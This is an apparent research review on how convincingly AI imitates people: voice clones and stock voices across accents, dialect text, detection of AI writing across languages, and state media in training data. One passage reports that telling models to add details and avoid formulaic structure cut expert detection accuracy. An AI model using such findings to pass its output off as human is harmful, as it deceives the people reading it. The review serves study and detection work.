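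The evidence on familiarity is stronger than the evidence on coverage. Participants who knew a particular actor well judged the same fakes as participants who didn't, so the training data behind those fakes was the same for both groups. But participants knew these actors only from screens and photographs. A colleague or a sister, who has spent thousands of hours with someone in person, might notice errors that a fan would miss.

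No published study appears to have given a model only the names of people at every level of fame and asked viewers whether the results are photographs. Alper and colleagues covered the range of fame but did not ask viewers whether the pictures were real. Kramer and colleagues did ask viewers, but only about the most famous people. An experiment that did both might well find that fame affects likeness much more than realism. If an image model is asked for a village pharmacist by name, it will probably produce a realistic picture of someone else, which could fool strangers but not the pharmacist's customers.

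## Accents, stock voices and voice clones

A faked phone call from the same pharmacist would have to reproduce her accent as well as her voice. Companies sell two kinds of synthetic speech that can do accents. A stock voice is ready-made and labelled with an accent, such as "Indian" or "Australian", while a voice clone copies a particular person from a recording. If an accent's coverage in the training data determines how convincing a voice is, clones of people with rare accents should be about as poor as stock voices with those accents. The clones should be much better if a recording can make up for sparse training data.

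### Which accents speech datasets contain

Public speech collections contain far fewer words than text collections. AudioSet, which consists of ten-second YouTube clips, contains about 52 million spoken words. C4, the collection of web pages that Kandpal and colleagues used for their retraining test, contains 153 billion words and takes up less than a third as much disk space. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures in an audit of 175 audio datasets that appeared in research papers between May 2023 and May 2024.

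Only 24 percent of the speech datasets came from scraping the web. The builders of the rest made new recordings, adapted older datasets or, occasionally, bought the material. A count of web pages is therefore a poor guide to the voices in a speech dataset. English dominates here too. Of the 77 speech datasets whose languages Agnew and colleagues checked, 50 contained only English. A few sources also recur often. Of the 59 papers on speech, 35 referred to LibriVox, where volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud, or to a dataset derived from it.

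Accents are harder to count than languages because few dataset builders record them. Agnew and colleagues examined nine large or popular audio datasets, some of them music collections, and found accent information only in LibriVox and VCTK, a set of studio-quality readings by 110 English speakers. They also listed Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences into their own microphones, as having no accent information. This looks wrong or at least out of date, because Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) gives the accents that volunteers reported for its English recordings. The hours below are estimates based on the average clip length of 5.3 seconds.

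| Self-declared accent | Share of clips | Speakers | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.2% | 10,918 | 840 |
| England | 7.9% | 3,419 | 300 |
| India and South Asia | 5.9% | 3,011 | 220 |
| Australia | 2.7% | 941 | 100 |
| Scotland | 2.6% | 267 | 100 |
| Southern Africa | 2.3% | 429 | 90 |
| Ireland | 0.4% | 266 | 16 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | under 0.1% | 74 | 2 |
| None given | about 42% | about 76,500 | 1,600 |

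About three quarters of the speakers didn't report an accent, so the true shares could be quite different. The labels don't include West or East African English, so Nigerian speakers presumably appear under "Other" or with no accent at all. Hours of speech can also mislead because they don't show how many people were recorded. Scotland and Australia have almost the same number of hours, but the Scottish recordings come from fewer than a third as many people, which probably makes it harder for a model to distinguish the accent from the traits of individual speakers.

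Some of this speech would be of little use for building voices. When Agnew and colleagues listened to samples from Common Voice, they often heard background noise, including keyboard clicks as volunteers stopped recording. Mozilla intends the collection for speech recognition, where noise matters less. The problems are often worse outside English. Slator's *Google Flags Serious Data Quality Issues in Public Multilingual Speech Datasets* reports that Google researchers found short, repetitive recordings and too few speakers in many of the languages covered by Common Voice and two other popular collections.

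Broad accent labels can also hide gaps. *SteerDuplex* (2026), a paper on models for spoken conversation, describes recordings from 2,998 speakers with 15 accent labels. Four labels are for American accents, while one covers all of Africa outside South Africa. A developer could have recordings for every label and still have none from Ghana.

Companies disclose even less. The papers in Agnew and colleagues' review used 77 proprietary datasets, and the owners had not released 61 of them. OpenAI trained its transcription model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio, and Google trained a speech recognition model on a million hours from YouTube, but nobody outside these companies can count the accents in those recordings.

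### Stock voices that listeners with the same accent reject

Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested two commercial voice services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They generated 58 stock voices with the five accent labels both services offered in 2024, and had each voice read a simple passage. The 250 listeners, recruited online, heard only voices labelled with their own accent. They were not told this, and were asked to pick the accent from the five labels.

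| Accent label | Listeners who agreed, ElevenLabs | Listeners who agreed, Speechify |
|---|---|---|
| American | 100% | 98% |
| British | 82% | 90% |
| Indian | 12% | 67% |
| African | 10% | 78% |
| Australian | 0% | 81% |

Listeners who disagreed with an Indian, African or Australian label generally thought the voice was British or American. So an Australian who chose an ElevenLabs "Australian" voice for an advertisement would have got a voice that other Australians thought was foreign.

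Each figure in the table is based on only six voices, or four for Speechify's Indian accent, because Michel and colleagues chose up to three voices for each combination of service, accent and pitch. The zero for Australian therefore means that six particular ElevenLabs voices failed. This is strong evidence of what an ElevenLabs customer would have found in 2024, but weaker evidence of what the company's model could produce.

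Participants also rated each voice from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as naturalness, pleasantness and clarity. Average ratings did not differ significantly by accent. Voices with the four other labels scored 0.07 to 0.16 points higher than American ones, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. ElevenLabs scored 0.29 points higher than Speechify overall. But most people who rated its "African" voices thought the speaker was American or British. Those ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well ElevenLabs renders African accents, though they do show that a voice can sound good with the wrong accent.

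In interviews with 26 people, Michel and colleagues heard a different complaint about stock voices. One Indian participant said the only Indian option on a voice assistant sounded like a stereotype and sometimes felt like mockery. This listener recognized the voice as Indian but found it unconvincing. Listeners choosing between five broad labels can't report that kind of failure, so even Speechify's better figures may overstate how convincing its voices are.

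### Clones of people with the same accents

For the second experiment, Michel and colleagues cloned voices from the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection of recordings of people reading in English. Another 250 people listened to pairs of a real recording and its clone, again in their own accent and without knowing which was which. They rated how well one voice reproduced the other's way of speaking, from 1 to 100 percent. Ratings averaged 69 percent for Speechify and 78.5 percent for ElevenLabs, and each service scored about the same across the five accents.

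Participants also rated how natural each voice sounded and did not consistently prefer the real recordings. They more often favoured the clone for African and British accents with Speechify, and for American and British accents with ElevenLabs. However, the differences between accents were not statistically significant.

The 78.5 percent and the other scores are best read as measures of similarity, useful for comparing accents and services, rather than as the share of an accent that a clone keeps. Nobody rated pairs of real recordings of the same person, which might also have scored well below 100. Listeners were always asked how well the first voice matched the second, but the order was random, so some were in effect rating how well the original imitated the clone. The archive's speakers are also mostly immigrants, whose accents may have been milder or more mixed than those of people who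 stayed in their home countries.

Each interview participant supplied a one-minute recording and then listened to it, followed by a clone from each service. Eight people felt Speechify had neutralized their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. Six said the ElevenLabs clone overdid their accent or sounded "put through a filter", but eight found it indistinguishable from their own recording. An Australian participant noticed that the clone stumbled over a word just as they had, and wondered whether the researchers had played the recording again.

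British and American participants made up four of the eight people whose accents Speechify had flattened, including one from the American South and one from Wales, and five of the six who heard exaggeration from ElevenLabs. That is more complaints than we would expect if thin coverage caused these faults. However, although the label "British" is well covered, much of the speech behind it may come from a few prestigious accents, so a Welsh speaker could be nearly as badly covered as a Kenyan one. Nobody can check this without the companies' data. The sample is also tiny, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts.

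### What the contrast suggests about coverage

ElevenLabs did far worse than Speechify at providing Indian, African and Australian stock voices, but better at cloning people with those accents. A minute of a person's speech apparently supplied much of what the stock voices lacked. This is hard to explain if a model can only reproduce accents that are common in its training data, so the result favours the adaptation view.

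However, the clones also suggest that the model behind them already had some ability to produce these accents. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) describes a design in which one neural network turns a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that summarizes features such as timbre and tone. A second network, already trained on many speakers to read text aloud, uses the voiceprint to generate speech in that voice. The recording determines whose voice is produced, but the ability to pronounce words in that voice comes from the earlier training. If few of the earlier speakers had a similar accent, the second network might keep the timbre but use more common pronunciations. That would produce the flattening that people heard from Speechify, though neither company has published enough about its system to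 confirm this.

If ElevenLabs' model could already produce an Australian accent, its Australian stock voices may be poor because someone at the company, or an automatic process, chose or labelled them badly, which is a better explanation than thin training data. Speechify evidently had more acceptable voices to offer. We would have to suppose that Speechify had much more Australian speech in its training data to explain that difference by coverage.

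The order of the accents doesn't fully match coverage either. Common Voice has about twice as much South Asian speech as Australian, but listeners accepted Speechify's Australian voices more often than its Indian ones. This is weak evidence against the coverage view, because Common Voice may not resemble the data Speechify used. American and British voices did come first at both services, as the coverage view predicts.

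In the two experiments, listeners also did different tasks. They chose an accent label for the stock voices but compared the clones with an original, so the rise from 12 percent to 78.5 percent does not measure improvement. Asking listeners to name the clones' accents would have made the results comparable. To find the effect of coverage, researchers would need to train the same speech model on different amounts of, say, Nigerian English and then clone the same Nigerian speakers with each version. Without that experiment, or at least a count of the accents in the companies' data, researchers can only guess whether missing data caused the poor stock voices.

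### How often clones pass as human

Lavan and colleagues came closer to isolating what a real speaker's recording adds to a synthetic voice. Besides the clones described earlier, they used ElevenLabs to make 40 generic voices by specifying only a sex, an age group and an accent. They matched each generic voice to one of the 40 real speakers and regenerated it until the accent sounded right to them. In their final experiment, 50 British listeners judged 39 percent of the generic voices to be human, compared with 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the real recordings.

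Thin coverage of the accents can't explain this 31-point gap, because 36 of the 40 voices were American or British. Even in the best-covered accents, the generic voices usually failed to pass as human. Voices cloned from real people passed much more often, perhaps because they kept small irregularities in rhythm and emphasis. The set included only two Australian and two Indian speakers, too few to show whether the gap is wider for those accents.

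*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* used a larger and more varied set of speakers, but all 220 were native English speakers living in the United States. Its 300 listeners judged clips that were mostly a few seconds long, and took about 39 percent of the clones for real people and about a third of the real people for AI. The regression found no significant effect of the speakers' or listeners' age or gender on accuracy, but it did not include accent.

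| Experiment | Synthetic voices | Synthetic voices judged human | Real recordings judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* | Clones of 220 US speakers | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | Clones of 40 speakers | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | 40 generic voices | 41% | 81% |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same clones of 40 speakers | 49% | 56% |

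The recordings of real people in the second and third rows are identical, but good fakes made listeners doubt them: listeners called the real voices human in 62 percent of trials when the other voices were clones and in 81 percent when the others were generic. How often listeners judge a voice to be human therefore depends partly on the other voices in the experiment and on how the researchers prepare the listeners. Ivory and colleagues gave participants the same kind of practice with voices as with faces, but participants still sorted only 54 percent of the voices correctly and tended to be no more confident when right than when wrong.

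Participants in that study who said they had listened for breathing did slightly better. This is odd, because the clips came from Lavan and colleagues, who had edited the breaths out of both the real and the cloned speech. Perhaps some traces remained. The editing also means that the study compared polished fakes with real recordings that had lost some of the sounds that make speech seem human.

A voice clone passes as a particular person more easily than it passes as human. In the identity test described earlier, listeners judged two genuine clips of one speaker to be the same person in a median of 100 percent of trials, compared with 83 percent for a clone and its original. The researchers had not told these listeners that any voices might be artificial, and people answering the phone usually get no such warning either. Extra listening time may help only people who are already suspicious,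 since longer clips made the other group better at spotting clones but made this group more likely to say that two clips came from the same person.

The reliability of deepfake speech detection software across accents is also largely unknown. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 datasets that researchers use to build and test detectors. Twenty-five contained a single language, usually English or Chinese, and accent information was largely absent. Many of the datasets also reuse speech from the same few sources, including VCTK. A detector can therefore learn quirks of those recordings, score well on a supposedly new test that shares them, and fail on a speaker from somewhere else.

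None of these experiments used the newest systems. Ivory and colleagues' 2026 study reused clones that Lavan and colleagues had made by October 2024, and Michel and colleagues used a model that ElevenLabs released in 2023. No published test appears to cover 2026 voice systems across a wide range of accents. Newer clones may well pass more often, and ElevenLabs may have replaced its unconvincing stock voices.

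### Listeners who know the accent or the speaker

Lavan and colleagues found that British listeners rated British voices as more real than American ones and more often judged them to be human. The coverage view would suggest the opposite, since American English is probably more common in the training data. The preference did not differ consistently between real and synthetic voices, so the listeners seem to have been more willing to accept a familiar accent in general, rather than better at telling real speakers from fakes. Kramer and colleagues found something similar with celebrities' faces, where familiarity mainly led people to accept more of the genuine photographs.

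Michel and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Njie, Lavan and McGettigan, which found that familiarity with a speaker, as well as familiarity with an accent, helps people judge who is talking. A daughter should therefore have a better chance than a stranger of noticing that a clone of her father's voice is fake. But the study was about recognizing voices, not detecting clones, and a good clone may preserve the features she recognizes him by.

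The studies of clones that pass as human all used strangers recruited online, so they don't show whether people who know a speaker would detect a clone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* cites research in which people who heard only the sound of political speeches could tell real from fabricated ones at better than chance. Most listeners were familiar with the politicians, but they also knew their opinions and could have noticed an unlikely statement. Michel and colleagues' 26 interviewees heard clones of their own voices, and eight still found the ElevenLabs clone indistinguishable from the recording. However, they had just listened to the original, and people are used to hearing their own voice from inside their heads, so a parent or colleague might be a better judge.

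Familiarity with a speaker also affects how people judge a clone. Lavan and colleagues mention related experiments in which listeners rated clones as warmer and more competent than recordings of the same people, but only if they did not know the speakers. When listeners knew the speaker, their ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the real voice. An imperfect clone of a friend might therefore make a worse impression than an equally imperfect clone of a stranger, even on someone who doesn't realize it is artificial.

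Jaggy and colleagues used voiceprints to measure how closely German speakers' voices resembled their listeners'. People found strangers' voices more likable and trustworthy when those voices were similar to their own, while sounding like the average speaker had no such benefit. A fraudster with a short recording of a target could in principle choose a matching voice, even if no training data included anything about the target. But the study measured first impressions of real human voices, so it remains unknown whether a matched synthetic voice would persuade anyone to do or believe anything.

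## Written dialects and smaller languages

Writing can convey a dialect only through grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Most research on whether models can write in dialect concerns African American English, which many but not all Black Americans speak. Under its grammatical rules, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he at home" is complete without "is". If training data coverage determines how convincing a model is, imitations of this dialect should be poor, because the data contains very little of it. Readers should also find AI text easier to spot in Vietnamese or Arabic than in English.

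### How filtering changes dialect coverage

C4, the collection of English web pages used in several experiments described earlier, comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. Its builders deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms, originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the collection with and without this filter. They identified dialects with a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data on ethnicity.

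The list removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Much of what it removed was harmless. In a sample of the deleted pages, only about 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics. In the finished collection, 97.8 percent of documents were in White-aligned English, 0.09 percent in Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07 percent in African American English.

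Newer collections rely more on classifiers that score page quality. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) audited 12 open collections and found that African American English made up between 0.007 and about 0.18 percent of documents in most of them. The exception was FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, at 0.0009 percent, or about one document in 110,000. They also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to discard African American English than the mainstream English associated with White Americans.

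Filtering is probably not the main reason African American English makes up so little of C4. Without the word list, its share would still have been only 0.11 percent. Most of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation in the dialect over tweets and song lyrics, but the web has few such transcripts. Many speakers also write in standard English, especially at work or school, so the dialect would be rarer in web text than in speech even without filtering.

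These counts also depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with training in linguistics check 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out. Only 23 percent of those it was most confident about contained recognizable features of the dialect. Many of the texts that failed the check were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

C4 contains about 60,000 documents that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be African American English. Applying the reviewers' judgements to these suggests that about 25,000 really have features of the dialect. The reviewers thought that about half of such texts were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker, which leaves roughly 12,000 documents out of 365 million. (The classifier was less sure about another 220,000, some of which are presumably genuine.)

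The rest includes social media posts in which companies imitate the dialect. About 12 percent of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. A model that learned from these pages might therefore produce the dialect, but in a performed or exaggerated form.

### Which AI texts fool expert readers

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of AI writing across languages. Nineteen native speakers, all language-technology researchers or students who knew AI text well, tried to tell human writing from the output of 11 models. Their average accuracy was 87.6 percent across 16 datasets in nine languages.

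The individual results are more useful than that average, which is a poor guide to any one language. The average gives equal weight to 21 tests, six of which were in Chinese. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for Japanese news, 86.4 and 62 percent, and only the lower one produces an average of 87.6 percent.

| Text | Task | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries of a paper's peer reviews | Pick the human text from a pair | 1 | 99.8% |
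| Chinese answers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site (GPT-4o) | Pick from a pair | 5 | 99.6% |
| Arabic news from the newspaper Youm7 | Pick from a pair | 1 | 92.7% |
| Vietnamese news summaries | Pick from a pair | 1 | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pick from a pair | 2 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pick from a pair | 1 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | Judge one text at a time | 1 | 50.1% |

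Readers caught nearly every AI text in English and Chinese, which are among the best-covered languages, but the reader of the Arabic tweets did no better than chance. Arabic has a much smaller share of web pages, and its regional dialects presumably account for only part of that share. If AI text were simply harder to detect in better-covered languages, the results would be close to the reverse.

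The high scores reflect the models' habits more than any weakness in English or Chinese. In the English test, models used headings such as "Strengths" and "Weaknesses" and often announced a decision, which human reviewers rarely did. On Zhihu, people sometimes were rude, told personal stories or wrote only a few words, while the models gave tidy, helpful answers. Post-training probably encourages much of this tidiness.

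A user can remove some of these signs by changing the prompt. When Wang and colleagues told the models to include specific details and avoid formulaic structure, average accuracy fell to 72.5 percent across 13 tests. Accuracy on the Youm7 articles fell from 92.7 to 52 percent. The main clue had been that the model split those articles into short sections. The Zhihu answers remained easy to spot, with 94.3 percent accuracy.

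The Arabic tweets were in Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf dialects. The reader saw two AI tweets for every human one, so calling every tweet AI would have been right 67 percent of the time. The reader judged 64 percent of the human tweets to be human, barely more than the roughly 57 percent of AI tweets judged the same way.

This is weaker evidence of skill in dialect than it looks. Tweets are short, so a model has few chances to make mistakes, and the prompt asked only for "a random tweet", so the model could stick to subjects and phrases it handled well. The reader also had nothing to compare each tweet with. Few people are native speakers of all four dialects, so the reader was probably judging some as an outsider. The reader took GPT-4o's Levantine tweets for human 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for genuine ones, but someone from Beirut or Damascus might have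 judged them differently.

The Vietnamese results are harder to attribute to the task, since both tests used pairs of texts and GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia passages were difficult because Wikipedia is so common in training data. This explanation applies the coverage view to a kind of writing rather than a language. It's plausible because Wikipedia introductions follow conventions that a model could learn from many examples.

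However, the researchers had also told GPT-4o to match the length of each original Wikipedia passage, which removed an obvious clue. In the Kazakh test they asked only for a paragraph, and readers identified about 80 percent of the pairs correctly. The readers noticed repeated sentence endings, flattery and a lack of dates and figures. Kazakh probably has less text online than Vietnamese, which could explain the gap between the two results, but so could the different instructions or the different readers.

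The Vietnamese Wikipedia result also depends on one reader, an undergraduate. With 600 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so this reader was close to guessing, but another might have noticed more. By contrast, five people read the Chinese answers, and all scored at least 99 percent.

Most people targeted by a deception would have less practice than any of these readers. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues cite, experts averaged above 90 percent at detecting AI text, while people with little experience of it scored 48 percent in English and 54 percent in Chinese.

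### How Black Americans judge imitations of African American English

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interviews and tweets. Some continuations were the original speaker's or writer's own words, and others came from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. The participants, who did not know which were which, rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

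| Statement about the text | Human | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: has features of the dialect | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Interviews: sounds like a Black American | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Interviews: sounds like mockery | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Tweets: has features of the dialect | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Tweets: sounds like a Black American | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
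| Tweets: sounds like mockery | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' dialect was about as authentic as the transcribed speech. On most ratings the models matched or exceeded the human text, which is surprising given how little of the dialect is in the training data. But if real speakers use a dialect feature occasionally and a model uses it in every sentence, the model will score higher for dialect features and be less accurate. The researchers say some speakers could find the extra features excessive.

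Participants slightly agreed that Llama's tweets sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans, and were close to neutral on whether they would be offended if a chatbot wrote them. They disagreed with both statements for the tweets written by people.

The human texts were also an imperfect standard. The interviews were transcripts of speech, some including the transcribers' notes on laughter, and participants doubted that the human tweets contained the dialect. Participants didn't have to judge whether a person or a machine had written a text, so the ratings don't measure how often the imitations would pass as human.

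With instructions alone, all three models sometimes refused, ignored the instructions or wrote something that didn't fit the interview. They did best when the prompt included two to five real exchanges from other interviews. This supports the adaptation view, although so few examples can hardly teach a model a whole dialect. They probably helped it use what it had already learned.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) used longer texts and got less favourable results. They took 100 ten-turn dialogues and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve students who regularly used the dialect rated the results. The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

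Ratings generally fell as the dialect became heavier. The heavy versions contained more than three phonetic respellings per turn, and Finch and colleagues think this made them seem exaggerated and offensive. The researchers had asked for the language of a middle-aged woman, but evaluators commented that most models sounded like a young man. (In speech, an African American voice improved the ratings, most of all when it read standard English.)

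### When people want a model to use the dialect

Speakers of African American English may find a chatbot's use of the dialect accurate and still not want it from a machine, so their dislike doesn't prove that the imitation is poor. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Respondents tended to want standard English in formal settings, such as email. They were more open to the dialect in casual ones, and many wanted to choose for themselves. They found it more acceptable for the system to detect and match the user's dialect in text messages than elsewhere.

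Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested what people do as well as what they say they prefer. They showed 498 speakers of African American English two short videos and asked difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. An AI agent offered answers in standard English for one video and in African American English for the other. Participants could accept each answer or answer the question themselves.

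Roughly 400 people recognized that one agent was using African American English. They accepted slightly more answers from the standard English agent, by 0.12 standard deviations, and trusted it more, by 0.19 standard deviations. Because these comparisons include only people who recognized the dialect, the preference doesn't come from a failure to produce recognizable African American English.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons. One person wrote that the dialect "sounds like a joke and not natural", and others objected to a machine using it at all or associated it with incorrect English. Other participants liked the dialect and said it sounded like them. The agent used ten phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance instead of generating replies live, which may have made it sound more forced.

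The effect also differed between groups. In the same study, 487 people who used LGBTQ slang found the standard English agent less frustrating but felt more of a personal connection with the one that used their slang. Their trust in and reliance on the two agents did not differ significantly.

These results suggest that matching a target's dialect does not automatically make a model more persuasive. But everyone in the experiment knew they were dealing with an AI. The drawback might shrink or disappear if people were deceived into thinking a message came from a neighbour, because they would have no reason to resent a machine for using the dialect.

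### Standard English by default, stereotypes on request

Chatbots seem to use standard English by default. Sandoval and colleagues treat this as common knowledge about models in the United States, but none of these studies measured how often a chatbot replies in standard English to someone who writes in dialect. The evidence for stereotyped output is more direct, though it comes from models that researchers had asked to use African American English. Both faults could have the same cause if training data contains a great deal of standard English and a small, distorted sample of African American English.

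Models change their answers when a question is in dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same exam questions in standard English and in African American English. With the dialect versions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent on social science and from 80.4 to 68.7 percent on the humanities, but by less than two points on logic puzzles. All seven models also gave easier-to-read explanations when the question was in dialect, typically closer to high-school than college level.

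Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors another model made when it converted the questions into dialect. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back, 93.7 percent had kept their meaning, so these errors might explain a few points of the drop but probably not all 14. Exam questions are also rarely written in African American English, and a model might do better with an ordinary message. Still, a model that misunderstands what a dialect speaker writes will have trouble keeping up a conversation, even if its own sentences look authentic.

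### From a short post to a conversation

The best results for imitation come from short texts. The generated Arabic tweets passed as genuine about as often as real ones, and Black Americans judged that single continuations by GPT-4o mini sounded more like a Black American than the human originals did. In the ten-turn dialogues, speakers preferred standard English and disliked heavy dialect. The two American studies asked different questions, so length may not be the only reason their results differ.

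Length matters partly because errors accumulate. If each sentence had a 3 percent chance (an invented figure) of containing a slip that a native speaker would notice, a two-sentence post would have a 94 percent chance of being clean, and a conversation in which the model writes 60 sentences would have a 16 percent chance. Real slips are unlikely to be independent, since a model that overuses a spelling will probably do so throughout. But the repetition is itself a clue, and readers can't get it from a single post.

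In conversation, speakers also have to vary their dialect with the subject and the listener. Finch and colleagues suspect that models don't capture this, and one LGBTQ participant in Basoah and colleagues' study complained that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly. Models can also stray from the subject. When Sandoval and colleagues included a model's earlier replies in the interview history, one off-topic reply tended to make later ones stray too.

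A live conversation could help the model in one way, because every message from a dialect speaker is a genuine example to copy. These messages might help much as real interview exchanges improved the models' continuations. Newer models may also keep to a dialect more consistently than those in these studies, most of which date from 2024 or earlier. To find out, researchers would have to let native speakers chat at length with either a person or a model, without telling them which, and record when they become suspicious, which none of these studies did.

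## Who wrote the web text in languages that have little of it

Some of the African American English in web collections comes from companies imitating the dialect, so you can't tell who wrote the pages by counting them. When a language has few pages, their writers can affect the opinions in a model's output as well as its style. If a government's news agency publishes much of the text in a language, a model trained on it may write fluently but have learned mainly the government's account of the country's politics.

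### How much of the text comes from state media

State media are news outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. They range from broadcasters with independent editors, such as the BBC, to outlets whose content the government controls, such as Russia's RT. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how many state media pages are in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, open collections of filtered Common Crawl text, the first in English and the second in other languages. The researchers took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control. They had a language model suggest the outlets' web addresses, checked these by hand, and extracted every page from the 1,183 addresses that remained. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, about half of them repeat captures of the same page.

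| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

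State media's share of web text is largest in Uyghur, but that share is only about 30,000 pages. They supply about 7 million pages in Russian, which make up only 1 percent of the total because there is so much other Russian text. State media don't always have a large share in languages with little web text. Tatar has nearly as many pages as Uyghur, but almost none of them came from the listed outlets. In Māori and Nynorsk, the state-funded publishers are public broadcasters that the database rates as independent.

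A "controlled" label doesn't show which government controls the outlet either. China's news agency, Xinhua, has this label, but so does the US-funded Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur. A Uyghur page from a controlled outlet could therefore contain Beijing's account of events or one hostile to Beijing.

State media supply only a tiny share of English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016. In late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers. Controlled outlets can therefore gain share without publishing more.

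The 93 percent figure partly reflects how outlets were labelled. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and State Media Monitor had just moved Voice of America and its sister outlets from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

The imbalance can be large on a particular dispute. The collection contains 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95 percent of the factual statements that the researchers extracted. The Russian articles describe the peninsula as having "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones say Russia annexed it. These counts leave out Ukraine's private newspapers, so the imbalance across all English-language news is probably smaller.

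### What models do with state media they retrieve

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also tested how models answer when a search tool supplies these articles. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. Supplying Wikipedia articles brought the English answers closer to Wikipedia's position in seven of eight settings. Supplying state media moved them further away in eight of 16 settings and closer in two. Wikipedia was both a source and the standard for a correct answer, so the comparison favours it.

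When the tool searched the media of every claimant, its answers differed less between languages than when it searched only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, but they were no more accurate. The answers differed most when the tool used that country's English articles, which are aimed at foreigners. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

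### Whether state media in training data changes answers

Developers can't easily remove what a model learned from a bad source in training, whereas a search tool can drop the source. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested for influence through training data in six linked studies, mostly about China. Chinese is not a low-resource language, but China is a useful case because its government writes scripts that newspapers must print, so researchers can trace the wording.

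Researchers gathered 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent.

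Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this wording had spread elsewhere. Counts based on web addresses, like those in the table above, miss such copies. Waight and colleagues report 41 matches for every page from Chinese Wikipedia, but they found the matches by their text and the Wikipedia pages by their web addresses. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia instead, the ratio was 12 to one.

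To test for an effect, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All versions then had the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model given no extra Chinese text.

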